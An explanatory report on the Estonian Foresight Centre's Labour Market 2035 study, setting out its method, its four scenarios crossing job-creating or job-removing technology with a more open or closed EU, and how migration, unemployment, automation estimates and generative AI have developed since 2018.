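# The Estonian Foresight Centre's Labour Market 2035 scenarios

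## How the Foresight Centre built the study

Labour Market 2035 (*Tööturg 2035*) is a study of how work and employment in Estonia might develop up to 2035. The Foresight Centre (Arenguseire Keskus), a think tank at the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, carried it out in 2017 and 2018. The Centre produced four scenarios. Each combines an assumption about whether technology mainly creates or mainly removes jobs with an assumption about whether the European Union opens or closes to workers from outside. The Centre did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

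### The Centre and its readers

Parliament set up the Centre in June 2016, in the same law that dissolved the Estonian Development Fund. Under the Riigikogu's *Foresight Act* (2016), the Centre belongs to the parliament's chancellery but works independently. A council of five outside experts approves its work plan. The parliament's Economic Affairs Committee, a business organisation, the President, the university rectors and the Academy of Sciences each appoint one member, and members of parliament or government may not serve. The Centre reports to the Economic Affairs Committee every year.

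The Centre writes mainly for parliament. Its head of research and its director, Kitsing and Danilov (2017), explained why parliament needed such a body in *Arvamus tuleviku kohta mõjutab praeguseid otsuseid* ("opinion about the future affects present decisions"). Ministries have capable analysts, but they mostly keep to their own field, while ageing and growing mobility affect every field at once. Policymaking also begins earlier than people tend to think, when parties write their election programmes. The drawback is the Centre's distance from the ministries. An outside assessment by the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI) project found that the Centre consults parliamentary committees but has only an implicit link to the executive.

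The labour market was one of the Foresight Centre's first subjects. Scenarios on pensions, the regional economy and global power relations followed within four years, according to the Riigikogu's *New Foresight Council elected entrepreneur Jaan Pillesaar as its Chair*. In July 2026 the Centre announced a study of lifelong learning in an ageing population, as The Baltic Times reported in *Foresight Centre to Start Researching the Future of Older People* (2026).

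### Scenarios and forecasts

The Estonian Qualifications Authority (Kutsekoda) runs OSKA, the state's system for forecasting labour and skills needs. Kutsekoda's *Estonian Labour Market Today and Tomorrow 2018* (2019) looked ahead to 2026 and warned of too few trained plumbers, carpenters and mechatronic engineers, and possibly too little work for newly trained bookkeepers and car mechanics. A vocational school can use a forecast like that to plan its places, and anyone can later check whether it was right. A scenario, by contrast, describes what would plausibly happen in Estonia if technology and Europe developed in particular ways, without claiming that they will.

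Kitsing and Danilov begin their case for scenarios with the poor record of forecasts. Even a careful forecast can cover a huge range. In 2017 the Bank of England's projection for British growth in 2019 ran from a two per cent contraction to a five per cent expansion, around a central path of one to two per cent. They also cite the oil company Shell, whose planners worked through the possibility of an oil crisis before 1973 and later that of a Soviet collapse, which most Western analysts had not considered at the time. Two famous successes at one company are weak evidence of how often scenario planning works, but they do illustrate its purpose, which is to prepare for events that currently look unlikely.

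### From the 2017 plan to the 2018 report

In June 2017 Kitsing and Danilov described plans for three parallel studies, on e-governance, productivity and the future of work, all with scenarios to 2030. They wanted to attach numerical indicators to each scenario. The work study was to connect population scenarios with changing forms of employment and their consequences for law and tax. The final scenarios instead ran to 2035 and were qualitative.

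On 14 June 2017 about 80 people met at Toompea Castle, the seat of parliament, for a seminar that covered all three subjects. Two of its six discussion groups dealt with the future rules of employment, and their notes are in Arenguseire Keskus' *Arutelugruppide kokkuvõtted* (2017). The project later held several seminars with opinion leaders, policymakers and experts, according to its English summary, *Labour Market 2035. Future Trends and Scenarios on Labour Market* (2018).

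The full report, Arenguseire Keskus' *Tööturg 2035*, is a book in Estonian. The method and definitions below come from a shorter account in the parliament's journal by Johanna Vallistu, an expert at the Centre: Vallistu (2018), in *Tööturg 2035. Tööturu tulevikusuunad ja -stsenaariumid*. Vallistu puts the number of contributors at more than twenty and the number of original studies at eight, but does not list the eight. Commissioning notes, library entries and Vallistu's own references point to these:

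- Piirits, Anniste and colleagues (2018), in *Eesti tööturg*, described the state of the Estonian labour market and its outlook. They worked at Praxis, an Estonian policy research centre.
- Anniste (2018), in *Rändetrendid maailmas, Euroopas ja Eestis*, covered migration trends in the world, Europe and Estonia.
- Masso, Järve and colleagues (2018), in *Tööga seotud sotsiaalkaitsemudelid ja nende sobivus alternatiivsete tööturuarengute korral Eestis*, examined how work-related social protection would cope with different labour-market developments.
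- Holts (2018), in *Understanding Virtual Work*, studied work done online and its prospects in Estonia.
- Lauren (2018), in *Rahvusvaheline mobiilsus ja töö*, studied international mobility, including short stays for work that involve no permanent move.
- *Future of work and flexible working in Estonia* dealt with flexibility that suits employees.
- RITA-ränne (2018), a research project on migration, projected population and employment to 2100. This is probably the study of long-term migration and demography that the English summary mentions.
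- A study of workers' legal status appears in the English summary by topic only.

That makes eight, though the match is an inference, and the last two entries are the least certain.

### The starting position, as known in 2018

Piirits and colleagues supplied the baseline for the scenarios. In 2017, 67.5 per cent of Estonians aged 15–74 had work, up from 55.2 per cent in 2010, when the country was coming out of a deep recession. Unemployment fell from 16.7 to 5.8 per cent over the same period. Manufacturing was the largest employer, with 19 per cent of all jobs, followed by trade and vehicle repair with 13.3 per cent. Employers were short of workers and under pressure to raise wages, and productivity was low.

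Employment rates varied widely by region, ethnicity and education. In Harju county, which contains Tallinn, 74.2 per cent of people had work, compared with 53.9 per cent in Ida-Viru in the north-east. Statistics Estonia's *Employment rate at record high in 2017* has the same two figures. Employment was 69.6 per cent among ethnic Estonians and 63 per cent among other residents, and that gap had grown from 2.4 percentage points in 2010 to 6.6. The gap by education was even wider. In 2016, 78 per cent of people with higher education had work, compared with 36.1 per cent of those with basic education.

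Population projections mattered most for a study reaching to 2035. If existing trends continued, the population would shrink by 125,000 by 2040, to 1,195,000, while the group aged 20–64 would shrink by 160,000. The second figure is larger because the number of older people would rise. The share of the population aged 65 and over would go from 18 to 27.6 per cent. Statistics Estonia's projection, made in 2014, was already four years old and assumed that more people would leave the country than arrive. But Piirits and colleagues reported that immigration was growing and would probably keep growing. The number of workers Estonia would have in 2035 therefore depended a good deal on migration, which became one of the study's two uncertainties.

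### The deductive method

In a deductive scenario exercise, the authors set the framework before they write any stories. They choose the main uncertainties, combine their possible states and work out what follows in each combination. The alternative is to collect plausible events and build the scenarios from them. The Centre's deductive method has five steps.

The study began with a list of outside influences on the Estonian labour market, which Vallistu groups under technology, new forms of work, and demography, including migration. The Centre selected two: the effect of technological development on the loss, change and creation of jobs, and the change in attitudes to labour migration in the European Union. It treated new forms of work as an outcome to be explained in each scenario, and population ageing as a background condition in all four.

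Next came two states for each uncertainty. Vallistu presents the definitions as simplified:

- **Job-creating technology:** jobs both disappear and appear, but the job-creating effect dominates. The precondition is the worldwide success of innovative business models, of technological development such as digitalisation, and of science and innovation.
- **Job-removing technology:** jobs both disappear and appear, but the job-removing effect dominates. The precondition is the worldwide success of automation.
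- **A more open European Union:** in the member states, migration policy and attitudes towards labour migration from third countries, meaning countries outside the Union, become more open.
- **A more closed European Union:** the same policy and attitudes become more closed.

Jobs appear and disappear in both technology states, and only the balance differs. Vallistu's overview table obscures this by shortening the second state to "jobs disappear". The migration states are also relative to the position in 2018. Each describes a direction of change, and neither means a fully open or fully closed border.

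The fourth step is to cross the two pairs.

| | More open European Union | More closed European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Job-creating technology** | 1. Talent hub Tallinn | 4. Self-reliant Estonia |
| **Job-removing technology** | 2. Global village of nomads | 3. New world of work |

The scenarios' names are safer to use than their numbers, because the ERR News article *Labour market need increasing for people with specific skills* presents them in a different order.

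In the last step the Centre added Estonian conditions to each cell, such as scarce capital in domestically owned industry and living standards that attract workers from poorer countries. For example, automation succeeds worldwide in both cells of the bottom row, but Estonian firms put it off only in Global village of nomads, because there they can easily hire cheaper labour from abroad.

### Are the two uncertainties independent?

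The scenarios' two dimensions are probably not entirely independent. Heavy job losses across Europe would give governments a reason to keep foreign workers out, while labour shortages would give them a reason to let more in. If so, the combinations "creating and open" and "removing and closed" would be more likely than the other two.

In the "Global village of nomads" scenario, technology mainly removes jobs, yet Vallistu suggests that the Union might open up because of a large labour shortage and pressure from employers. Reconciling the two takes an extra assumption about delay, which is that Estonian firms keep their labour-intensive methods at first and unemployment comes in the second half of the period.

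The design still works, because the method needs each of the four combinations to be possible, but not equally likely. Vallistu also avoids circularity by tying the technology states to global developments. If the Centre had defined them by what happens in Estonian firms, the supply of foreign labour would also have helped determine the technology state.

### What a two-by-two leaves out

The June 2017 seminar notes show much of what the Centre had to drop. One of the two employment groups proposed four uncertainties: how closely workers are tied to one employer, how many workers there are, how large the labour market is and how far it polarises. The other proposed five, among them people's ability to keep up with change, the supply of natural resources, and whether world politics moves towards openness or fragmentation. Participants also asked the Centre to consider the degree of state intervention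 and international security. Some of these factors appear in the scenarios as consequences. Security and the role of the state have no axis, so the framework does not vary them systematically.

A single scale from open to closed also doesn't show who is migrating, so the table has no obvious cell for a Europe that admits engineers but turns away cleaners. A group working on productivity at the same seminar had this problem too, and split one end of its labour-supply axis into two branches, one with mostly low-skilled refugees and the other with highly qualified specialists. Estonia's actual policy was already selective. It capped immigration from third countries at 0.1 per cent of its population a year, roughly 1,300 people, but as Piirits and colleagues noted, it had exempted IT specialists, start-ups and investors.

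The cap also raises a difficulty because it was Estonia's own rule, so the study's readers could affect part of what the study treats as an outside influence. Kitsing and Danilov had insisted that foresight deals with developments that decision-makers can affect, and that anything else is closer to academic futures research. Two external axes fit that principle only if the choices lie in how Estonia responds within each cell.

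### Why there are no probabilities

Nobody had a sound basis for calculating how likely each scenario was. There are no past cases that show how often the European Union becomes more or less open to foreign labour, and economists disagreed widely about how many jobs automation would remove. Assigning likelihoods can also narrow a discussion too soon. In 2017, one of the employment groups judged which end of each axis was more likely and wrote a single scenario from those judgements, so it did not explore the futures it considered less likely. In its report, as summarised by ERR News, the Centre treats all four scenarios as possible and advises readers to prepare for each.

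Presenting four scenarios side by side encourages readers to weight them equally, which nobody has argued for. This is a problem because a parliament with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for everything. Leaving out numbers also makes the scenarios hard to check. Under the Foresight Act, foresight includes monitoring whether scenarios come true, but Vallistu's account gives no agreed measure for "the job-creating effect dominates" or "more open".

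Vallistu answers that the scenarios are an aid for discussing dangers, opportunities and responses with policymakers, employers and workers. Vallistu also warns against treating them as predetermined, because much depends on what Estonians expect and where they put their effort and resources. Vallistu and Lüüs-Jakobs maintain this position in *What is strategic foresight?*, a guide for the Government Office updated in August 2025, where they stress that foresight is not prediction. This is a fair reply to anyone who would judge the scenarios as failed forecasts. It is a weaker reply to the problem of the missing factors, because people who meet to discuss four scenarios will mostly discuss what those scenarios contain.

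## The four scenarios step by step

| Scenario | Technology and EU migration | Labour demand | Migration flows | Growth prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talent hub Tallinn | Job-creating, more open | High, but with more gaps between jobs | Heavy in both directions, at all skill levels | Good conditions for fast growth |
| 2. Global village of nomads | Job-removing, more open | High at first, then unemployment | Large low- and medium-skilled inflow, later an outflow | Competitiveness declines in the long run |
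| 3. New world of work | Job-removing, more closed | Strong for specialists, falling for routine workers | Low, though many people want to leave | Limited |
| 4. Self-reliant Estonia | Job-creating, more closed | Rising for specialists, whom firms struggle to find | Few arrivals, some from other EU countries; emigration in the long run | May stall if firms fail to adopt new business models |

The numbering follows the parliament's journal, where Vallistu supplies the entries in the table and most of the reasoning behind them.

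### 1. Talent hub Tallinn

This scenario starts with innovative firms that sell abroad. They settle where many companies, especially start-ups, are already active and where foreign founders and technology specialists want to live. Because the European Union has opened up to workers from countries outside it, firms in Tallinn can hire the people they need. These specialists then attract more firms to the city, which attract more specialists.

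Growth raises incomes, and people with more money pay for more cleaning, childcare and personal training. This creates work for people with few qualifications, including immigrants. Vallistu cites an estimate by the economist Enrico Moretti that each new manufacturing job creates demand for 1.6 further jobs, while each new high-skilled job creates demand for 2.5. Moretti studied American cities, so the ratios could be quite different in Tallinn.

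Unemployment is low, and even long-established industries such as food production and retail can take part if they change how they work. But specialists earn far more than people in simple service jobs and gather in and around the capital, which widens the gap between it and the rest of the country. Vallistu also expects ethnic segregation. Many people, including low-skilled immigrants and Estonians for whom the change came too fast, feel like losers, although they may be better off than in the other scenarios.

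Migration can be heavy in both directions without people leaving for good. According to Lauren's study *Rahvusvaheline mobiilsus ja töö* ("international mobility and work"), which Vallistu draws on here, more people now move for short periods, out of curiosity about another culture or way of life as well as for pay. A specialist might spend a year on a project in Tallinn and then move on.

Growth in this scenario depends mainly on attracting people, and capital plays little part. The weak point is that openness alone can't explain why specialists would choose Tallinn, since a more open European Union also gives them access to Stockholm and Berlin. According to Vallistu, Estonia ranked 22nd for its appeal to talent in a 2018 index from the business school INSEAD, which is respectable for a small country but doesn't make Tallinn an obvious choice.

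### 2. Global village of nomads

In this scenario, automation succeeds abroad while Estonian firms recruit low-paid workers from poorer countries outside the EU. Because simple jobs attract plenty of applicants, employers have little reason to raise wages or buy machines. For some years this works well. Locals and newcomers find jobs easily, and few people's skills become outdated because firms keep doing what they did before.

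Estonian-owned manufacturers lack the money for large-scale automation, which adds to the delay. Foreign-owned ones could in principle get the money from their parent companies, but some parents have no interest in modernising an Estonian branch. Only some of the technically stronger foreign-owned firms keep up with developments abroad.

By the second half of the period at the latest, foreign competitors have become much more productive. Estonian firms must now invest, change their business model or close. Many can't adapt, and employment in some industries drops abruptly. Some of the people who lose routine jobs give up looking for work, and others go abroad. Automation has also raised unemployment in many other developed countries, so moving doesn't guarantee a job, and people without savings or sought-after skills have few options. In Estonia, a dispute breaks out over how much social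 protection immigrants should receive. Highly qualified people do better, because the firms that modernised want to hire them.

This chain of events depends on firms failing to prepare during the good years. A manager who saw the competition coming could save the money gained from cheap labour and buy machines later. Vallistu attributes the failure partly to a shortage of capital and partly to habit, since firms prefer their current way of working and don't ask staff to learn anything new. That is plausible for many small manufacturers, but it is an assumption about how managers behave.

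### A factory's choice

A small calculation shows why a firm might postpone automation and how this could go wrong. The figures are this report's own illustration, not the Centre's.

A factory can do one step of its production with a machine or with three workers, who produce the same amount. The machine costs €60,000 a year, including loan repayments, interest and upkeep. With open migration, each worker costs €18,000 a year, so the three cost €54,000. The factory saves €6,000 a year by keeping the workers.

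Now suppose that Estonia restricts migration and the cost of a worker rises to €22,000, while the machine and the product stay the same. Three workers now cost €66,000, which is €6,000 more than the machine. The machine becomes the cheaper option once a worker costs more than €20,000, a third of the cost of the machine.

Postponing the machine can still fail even if migration stays open. A foreign competitor with a much larger market might run the same machine day and night, so that this step costs it only €40,000 for the quantity the Estonian factory makes. The Estonian factory is still right to choose workers at €54,000 over a machine at €60,000, because it has too few customers to run the machine for longer. But if competition lowers the price until only €40,000 is left for this step, the factory loses €14,000 a year. It then needs more customers or a different product as well as a machine,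 and has to find the money while making a loss.

Restricting migration doesn't guarantee automation either, because the machine needs a technician to keep it running. If restrictions also make technicians scarce, and the factory has to spend an extra €10,000 a year to get one, the machine costs €70,000 a year and the three workers are cheaper again at €66,000 in total.

### 3. New world of work

A shortage of technicians is central to the New world of work scenario. Companies across the world use technology mainly to produce with fewer people. In Estonia, foreign-owned firms lead this change because they have better access to capital and to markets large enough for mass production. They cut routine jobs in factories and services, but they need highly qualified people to install and run the new systems, who are hard to find because migration is restricted. Unemployment therefore rises among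 routine workers while specialist jobs stay unfilled.

Foreign ownership has a different effect here than in Global village of nomads, where parent companies could leave an Estonian branch as it was. When labour is scarce, automating the branch makes more sense, but it also weakens the reason for having a branch in Estonia. Once wages make up only a small part of the costs, the owner may prefer to produce closer to its customers, for instance in Germany. Estonian-owned firms face the same shortage of capital as before, and those that survive the race to automate may have no money left for research. Investors come to see Estonia as a country with little innovation.

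An ageing population needs more care and medical services, which creates some jobs. But if incomes don't rise generally, people can't afford many of these services. The unemployed may look for work in Finland or Germany, but governments there are also wary of foreign labour, and those countries may have unemployment of their own. Migration therefore stays low even though many people, qualified or not, would like to leave.

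Some people respond by making work a smaller part of their lives. They accept a lower income and spend the time on their families, hobbies or community, or turn a hobby into a small business. Vallistu describes how people could come to see the loss of routine jobs as a release from the duty to work. This is more plausible for people who choose shorter hours than for people who can't find a job. Someone with savings or a working partner might welcome the change, but someone who has lost the household's only wage probably would not. Masso and colleagues, who studied social protection for the Centre, associate the same scenario with long-term unemployment and underemployment.

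### 4. Self-reliant Estonia

In this scenario, technology develops favourably. New business models create jobs around the world, and Estonian firms can modernise and export freely, but they can't easily bring in specialists from outside the European Union. A company that wants to sell in a distant market, for example, may need someone who knows both the product and the customers there, even if only for a few months.

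Without enough such people, Estonia doesn't develop a cluster of new companies like the one in Talent hub Tallinn. Start-ups and fast-growing technology firms prefer to settle in a global centre abroad, and successful Estonian ones may move there and take their jobs with them. The firms that stay focus on improving what they already do. Skills and living standards rise gradually, and new technology arrives in Estonia later than in the leading countries.

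Employers respond to the shortage by retraining their staff, hiring experts for single projects and luring them away from other companies. They also form virtual teams with people in third countries, who probably cost less than local staff, and managers have to learn to run teams that never meet. If this works well, the closed border does less damage, and Self-reliant Estonia becomes more like Talent hub Tallinn without the immigrants. Vallistu evidently thinks it would work only up to a point, since the lack of labour still slows growth in the long run.

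Estonia could also recruit from the rest of the Union, and might attract people from member states with lower living standards. But specialists are scarce throughout the Union in this scenario and could be very expensive. Soosaar, Matsulevitš and Urke (2026) make a similar point about the real labour market in *Tööturu Ülevaade*, the Bank of Estonia's labour market review. They point out that the whole Union is ageing, which limits how many workers Estonia can get from other member states.

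In this scenario, the number of skilled people limits growth, and scarce capital matters less than in the two scenarios where jobs disappear. Unemployment is low in the first half of the period, and slow progress holds back both inequality and prosperity.

### Migration since 2018

*Which Scenarios Are We Heading For?*, published in the parliament's journal in December 2020, was the first attempt to match events to the scenarios. It placed Estonia far from Talent hub Tallinn and found the situation "strikingly similar" to New world of work. The pandemic had closed borders and pushed up unemployment. The article added that this unemployment was different in nature and, with luck, mostly short-term. That caution was justified, as the employment rate later peaked at about 69 per cent in 2022–2023, by Soosaar and colleagues' figures, and far more foreigners came to work in Estonia than before.

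Estonia had 66,400 temporary foreign workers in 2023, including refugees and people with visas or residence permits, according to OSKA's 2025 study *Need for Foreign Labour*. They made up 8.8 per cent of total employment. Their number had nearly doubled since 2019, according to the study's main findings in OSKA's *Need for foreign labour until 2035*. EU citizens made up 9 per cent. Ukrainians made up 55 per cent, including 36 per cent under temporary protection, the status given to people who fled the war in Ukraine.

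Manufacturing employed more of these workers than any other sector. Refugees mostly started in low- and medium-skilled jobs that didn't require Estonian, and people on short stays also tended to do skilled manual or low-skilled work. In this respect Estonia resembled the early years of Global village of nomads, but workers in the scenario come because the Union relaxes its labour migration policy, whereas the refugees came because of a war. The decisive step in the scenario is that firms put off buying machines because they can hire migrants, and a count of workers can't show whether Estonian firms did this when they could hire Ukrainians.

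Estonia's own rules point towards other scenarios. The immigration quota of 0.1 per cent is still in force, but OSKA noted that its exemptions, which also cover fast-growing companies and top specialists, have become so numerous that both employers and migrants find the system hard to follow. A third of the people who came specifically to work were top specialists. Welcoming talent in this way is a feature of Talent hub Tallinn. But OSKA also forecasts that until 2035 Estonian schools and universities will produce about 1,400 too few top specialists and 700 too few skilled workers every year, and a persistent lack of specialists is closer to Self-reliant Estonia.

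The government now plans to let in more foreign workers for industry. From January 2027, amendments to the Aliens Act will allow extra residence permits for work in sectors with a labour shortage. A draft reported by Daily Baltic's *Estonia draft would allow 2,569 foreign workers in shortage sectors* (2026) caps the number for 2027 at 2,569. The 12 listed fields are mostly branches of manufacturing, along with transport and storage. These permits would come on top of a basic quota of 1,284, tripling the total, according to Tööstus' *Valitsus tõstab välistööjõu kvoodi kolmekordseks* (2026).

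The opening is cautious, since the extra permits can reach 0.2 per cent of the population only when the economy is growing. Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Valitsus loob ettevõtetele täiendavad võimalused kvalifitseeritud tööjõu kaasamiseks* that the interior minister, Igor Taro, called the policy conservative and the measure temporary. These are Estonian decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether the EU as a whole has become more open.

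Meanwhile the inflow has weakened. Soosaar and colleagues report that registered emigration slightly exceeded immigration in 2025, though unregistered moves could still change the balance. Staffing firms said that fewer Ukrainians were available each month, according to *«Нет смысла этим заниматься»* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. The firms were looking for replacements in Moldova and Central Asia, but permits were becoming slower and more expensive to get. OSKA expects that many Ukrainians may go home when the war ends, and that employers would find it hard to replace them quickly.

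Unemployment averaged 7.5 per cent in 2025, up from 5.8 per cent in 2017. It fell to 6.4 per cent in the last quarter, but only because fewer people were working or looking for work. In September 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that unemployment was falling and wages were rising, according to Xinhua's *Estonian government approves 2027 state budget bill* (2026).

The details of 2025 don't fit New world of work or the later years of Global village of nomads very well, although both combine higher unemployment with a shortage of specialists. In both scenarios, routine workers are the ones who lose their jobs. In 2025, however, the number of registered unemployed who had previously done unskilled work, or skilled work in farming, forestry or fishing, fell by almost a fifth, while former top specialists were the only group to grow. Manufacturers also did not replace people with machines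 on a large scale. Soosaar and colleagues found that manufacturing had lost 6.5 per cent of its employees since before the recession, while at the end of 2025 its real value added was still 14 per cent below its earlier peak. Firms had kept staff they didn't fully need because they expected skilled workers to be hard to find again.

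## Jobs, skills and education

How a worker fares in the scenarios depends largely on whether their job is routine, meaning mostly made up of predictable, repeated tasks. The Centre expected machines to take over such jobs first. It had several estimates of how many jobs this might affect, and they varied widely.

### The automation estimates

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Vallistu cites this alongside two later studies for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which estimated 9 and 14 per cent.

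Most of the gap comes from whether the researchers assessed whole occupations or individual jobs. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning specialists to judge whether computers could do all the work in 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to about 700. This approach counts every bookkeeper's job as automatable if bookkeeping is. The OECD studies used a survey that asked workers what they did in their jobs. Some bookkeepers also advise clients or train colleagues, which computers did badly at the time, so the studies found far fewer jobs at high risk.

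In these studies, "high risk" meant a probability of automation above 70 per cent. Piirits and colleagues also estimated a 47 per cent probability that machines could take over a typical Estonian job, compared with 48 per cent for the median job in the OECD. These figures do not show what share of jobs is at high risk. If each of 100 jobs had a probability of 47 per cent, none would be at high risk. If 47 of them had a probability of 90 per cent and the other 53 had 9 per cent, the average would still be about 47 per cent, but almost half the jobs would be at high risk.

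These figures describe what machines could technically do, not how many jobs will be lost, since an employer may still find workers cheaper. Vallistu also points out that the estimates include many jobs in which only some tasks would change. The potential for automating or reorganising work varied by industry, from 64 per cent in manufacturing and 60 per cent in transport to 26 per cent in education.

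The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Frey and Osborne judged by the computers of the early 2010s and considered jobs safest if they required perception, creativity or social intelligence.

### Which jobs shrink and which grow

Vallistu names occupations that grow or shrink, but the scenarios contain no job counts. The direction of change can differ between scenarios. Simple production jobs, for example, grow in the early years of "Global village of nomads" but shrink in "New world of work".

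| Scenario | Jobs that shrink | Jobs that grow |
|---|---|---|
| Talent hub Tallinn | Middle-skilled jobs, including bookkeeping and data entry | IT specialists, managers, project managers, experts in particular fields, operators of complex machines; also cleaners, childminders, personal trainers and counsellors |
| Global village of nomads | Few at first; later, low- and middle-skilled routine jobs | Mainly low-skilled jobs at first; later, highly qualified jobs in firms that have modernised |
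| New world of work | Routine jobs in production and services | Specialists who install and run automated systems; to a limited extent, care, medical and other services for older people |
| Self-reliant Estonia | Slow change, with no sudden losses | Highly qualified jobs; a few more in personal services |

Machine operators are among the growing occupations, although much factory work seemed automatable. Vallistu means operators who understand complicated processes, can control and improve them, and keep learning as the technology changes. Bookkeepers and data-entry clerks may lose their work suddenly and may not find a new occupation quickly, even in the Talent hub Tallinn scenario, where jobs are plentiful.

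### Polarisation

According to ERR News, the Centre reported that automation was already reducing low-skilled routine jobs, and that middle-skilled jobs were tending to disappear while new low-skilled ones appeared. Both can be true because low-skilled jobs need not be routine. Cleaning takes little training but is hard to automate because every home is different. Bookkeeping takes more training but follows fixed rules. If machines take over rule-based work, middle-skilled jobs decline while high-skilled and low-skilled jobs hold steady or grow, which economists call polarisation. The new service jobs often pay several times less than highly skilled ones, so a bookkeeper who becomes a cleaner earns much less.

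Moretti's job multipliers add to this effect. If the American ratio of 2.5 held in Tallinn, 100 new high-skilled jobs there would lead to 250 more, mainly in trade, construction and personal services. With a ratio of 1.6, 100 new manufacturing jobs would lead to another 160.

### What the scenarios imply for education

Vallistu cites projections by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for workers with higher education would rise by 8 per cent, while demand would fall by 5 per cent for those with medium education and 4 per cent for those with low education. McKinsey also expected demand for technological skills, from basic digital skills to programming, to grow by 55 per cent. That would affect far more people than those who work in IT.

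The scenarios differ in when people need training. In Talent hub Tallinn, people move from project to project and have to keep learning, and unemployment falls only if the state offers retraining and people take it up. In Self-reliant Estonia, employers pay for retraining from the start. In Global village of nomads, the need stays hidden for years, and then many people need new skills at once. This is probably the hardest scenario for an education system, which would have to expand just as tax revenue was falling.

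According to the Centre, new jobs would require either the ability to use technology or skills that machines could not copy, such as creative problem-solving, empathy and willingness to cooperate. It welcomed the growing number of complex jobs as a sign that Estonia was becoming a knowledge-based economy.

### What AI has changed

AI systems now do much of the cognitive work that the study classed as growing, including programming. OSKA's *The impact of artificial intelligence on workforce skills needs in business* deals with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This technology can automate customer interaction, idea generation and decision support, all of which people previously considered inherently human. Whether a job needs creativity or expert knowledge is therefore a much weaker guide to whether it is safe.

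Jobs may also change in a different order. Marko Saviauk, who runs Leanest, an Estonian company that brings AI into factories, says in Tööstusuudised's *Tehisaru on valmis, aga tehased veel mitte. Tööstuse järgmine pudelikael on masinates* ("AI is ready, but the factories are not yet") that AI can cut the time needed to prepare a sales quote by 70 to 80 per cent. On a production line, AI can decide which box a part belongs in, but a machine has to put the part there. Designing, building, delivering and testing such a machine can take a year, and an old production line may have no room for it. This is one supplier's experience, but it suggests that some office work is now easier to automate than factory work, which the 2018 estimates ranked near the top for automation.

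Saviauk also thinks factories can build simple applications themselves with AI, but still need people who understand system architecture, data and cybersecurity for critical software. If so, "IT specialist" is too broad a category for a list of growing jobs. Demand could fall for people who write simple programs and rise for those who design and check large systems. Cheaper software might also lead firms to order more of it, so the effect on the total number of jobs is hard to predict.

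The expected decline in bookkeeping and data entry needs less revision, because AI can also do this work. Polarisation is less certain, because it assumes that the number of jobs at the top will hold steady or grow. The multipliers could also work in reverse, since having fewer well-paid specialists would reduce spending on cleaners and personal trainers. Soosaar and colleagues found a rise in the number of unemployed former top specialists in 2025, which would fit this account, but a weak economy could also explain it.

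Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in Estonia* (2024), produced with Google, estimated that 61 per cent of Estonian jobs would involve working with generative AI, 34 per cent would probably remain unaffected and only 5 per cent were highly exposed. Such figures remain uncertain because the consultants, like Frey and Osborne, were judging by the technology of their time, and AI has since become much more capable. OSKA (2025) used the consultants' estimate that widespread use of generative AI would raise Estonia's GDP by up to 8 per cent within ten years, but by only 2 per cent if adoption were delayed by five years.

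The share of enterprises using at least one AI technology rose from 22 per cent (Statistics Estonia, 2025) to 34 per cent a year later (Statistics Estonia, *Science and technology*). OSKA reports that service firms were ahead of industry in 2025. But use within a firm is often not extensive. KPMG surveyed companies with a turnover of at least €5 million whose employees already used AI tools, and in 69 per cent of them only a limited part of the workforce did so (The Baltic Times, *Survey*, 2026). *Next phase of Estonia's digital transformation* (OECD, 2026) describes a similar pattern for digital tools, which many firms use for administration but few use in production and other core operations.

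### Forecasts to 2035

Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, expects employment in Estonia to grow by about 0.3 per cent a year up to 2035, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 per cent in the EU as a whole (*Skills forecast Estonia 2025*, 2025). Over twelve years this adds up to less than 4 per cent. Many people can still lose or find jobs when the net change is small, for example if thousands of bookkeepers lose their jobs while thousands of carers find work.

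OSKA's yearly shortfall of top specialists and skilled workers is a different measure, because it also counts the workers needed to replace retirees. OSKA expects the extra demand to be in information and communication, manufacturing, transport and storage, and health and social care. Foreign recruits could fill some of these jobs, but health and care workers need to know the language and hold recognised qualifications, so OSKA thinks recruiting them from abroad would take a separate state programme.

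The demand for care supports what Vallistu expected from an ageing population. The demand for specialists also matches the 2018 list, but it is the part of the forecast most exposed to AI. If AI lets one engineer or programmer do the work of two, the shortage could shrink or disappear even if the number of graduates stayed the same. A school that expands its programming courses to fill the forecast gap therefore takes a larger risk than one that trains more nurses. OSKA also uses scenarios alongside its forecasts, and its *Töö ja oskused 2035* ("work and skills 2035") has a chapter on scenarios for the future of work and how to use them in career planning.

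### Technology and productivity in Estonian firms

Estonia aims to raise labour productivity to 110 per cent of the EU average by 2035. *Eesti majanduse olukord ja väljavaated* (Männasoo, Rell and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to the Economic Affairs Committee, gives the 2025 level as 77 per cent, the same as in 2018. The University of Tartu researchers Maaja Vadi, Priit Vahter and Amaresh Tiwari calculate in *Innovatsiooni pimenurgad* (Sirp, 2026) that reaching the goal would take growth of nearly 4 per cent a year, which they consider rather unrealistic. The state's Eesti.ai programme has the even more ambitious target of doubling productivity by 2035, according to the Polish research institute IES (2026).

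In June 2026 the Foresight Centre published a short report on technology in Estonian firms. Its head of research, Uku Varblane, warned that companies might use AI only for single tasks and gain little from it, as told in AM's *Raport hoiatab* (2026). Estonian firms use AI more than the EU average, but their general level of digitalisation is only average and they lack digital data for training AI. The Centre had commissioned a study from the University of Tartu, which estimated how much technology raised productivity in 2000–2023:

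| Change in the firm | Manufacturing | Knowledge-intensive services |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Automation with reorganised work | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| AI alone | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| AI with reorganised work | 18.9% | 23.2% |

AM attributes the gains of 19 and 23 per cent to automation, but the presentation by Männasoo and colleagues attributes them to AI. The difference matters most in manufacturing, where automation combined with reorganised work raised productivity by about half as much.

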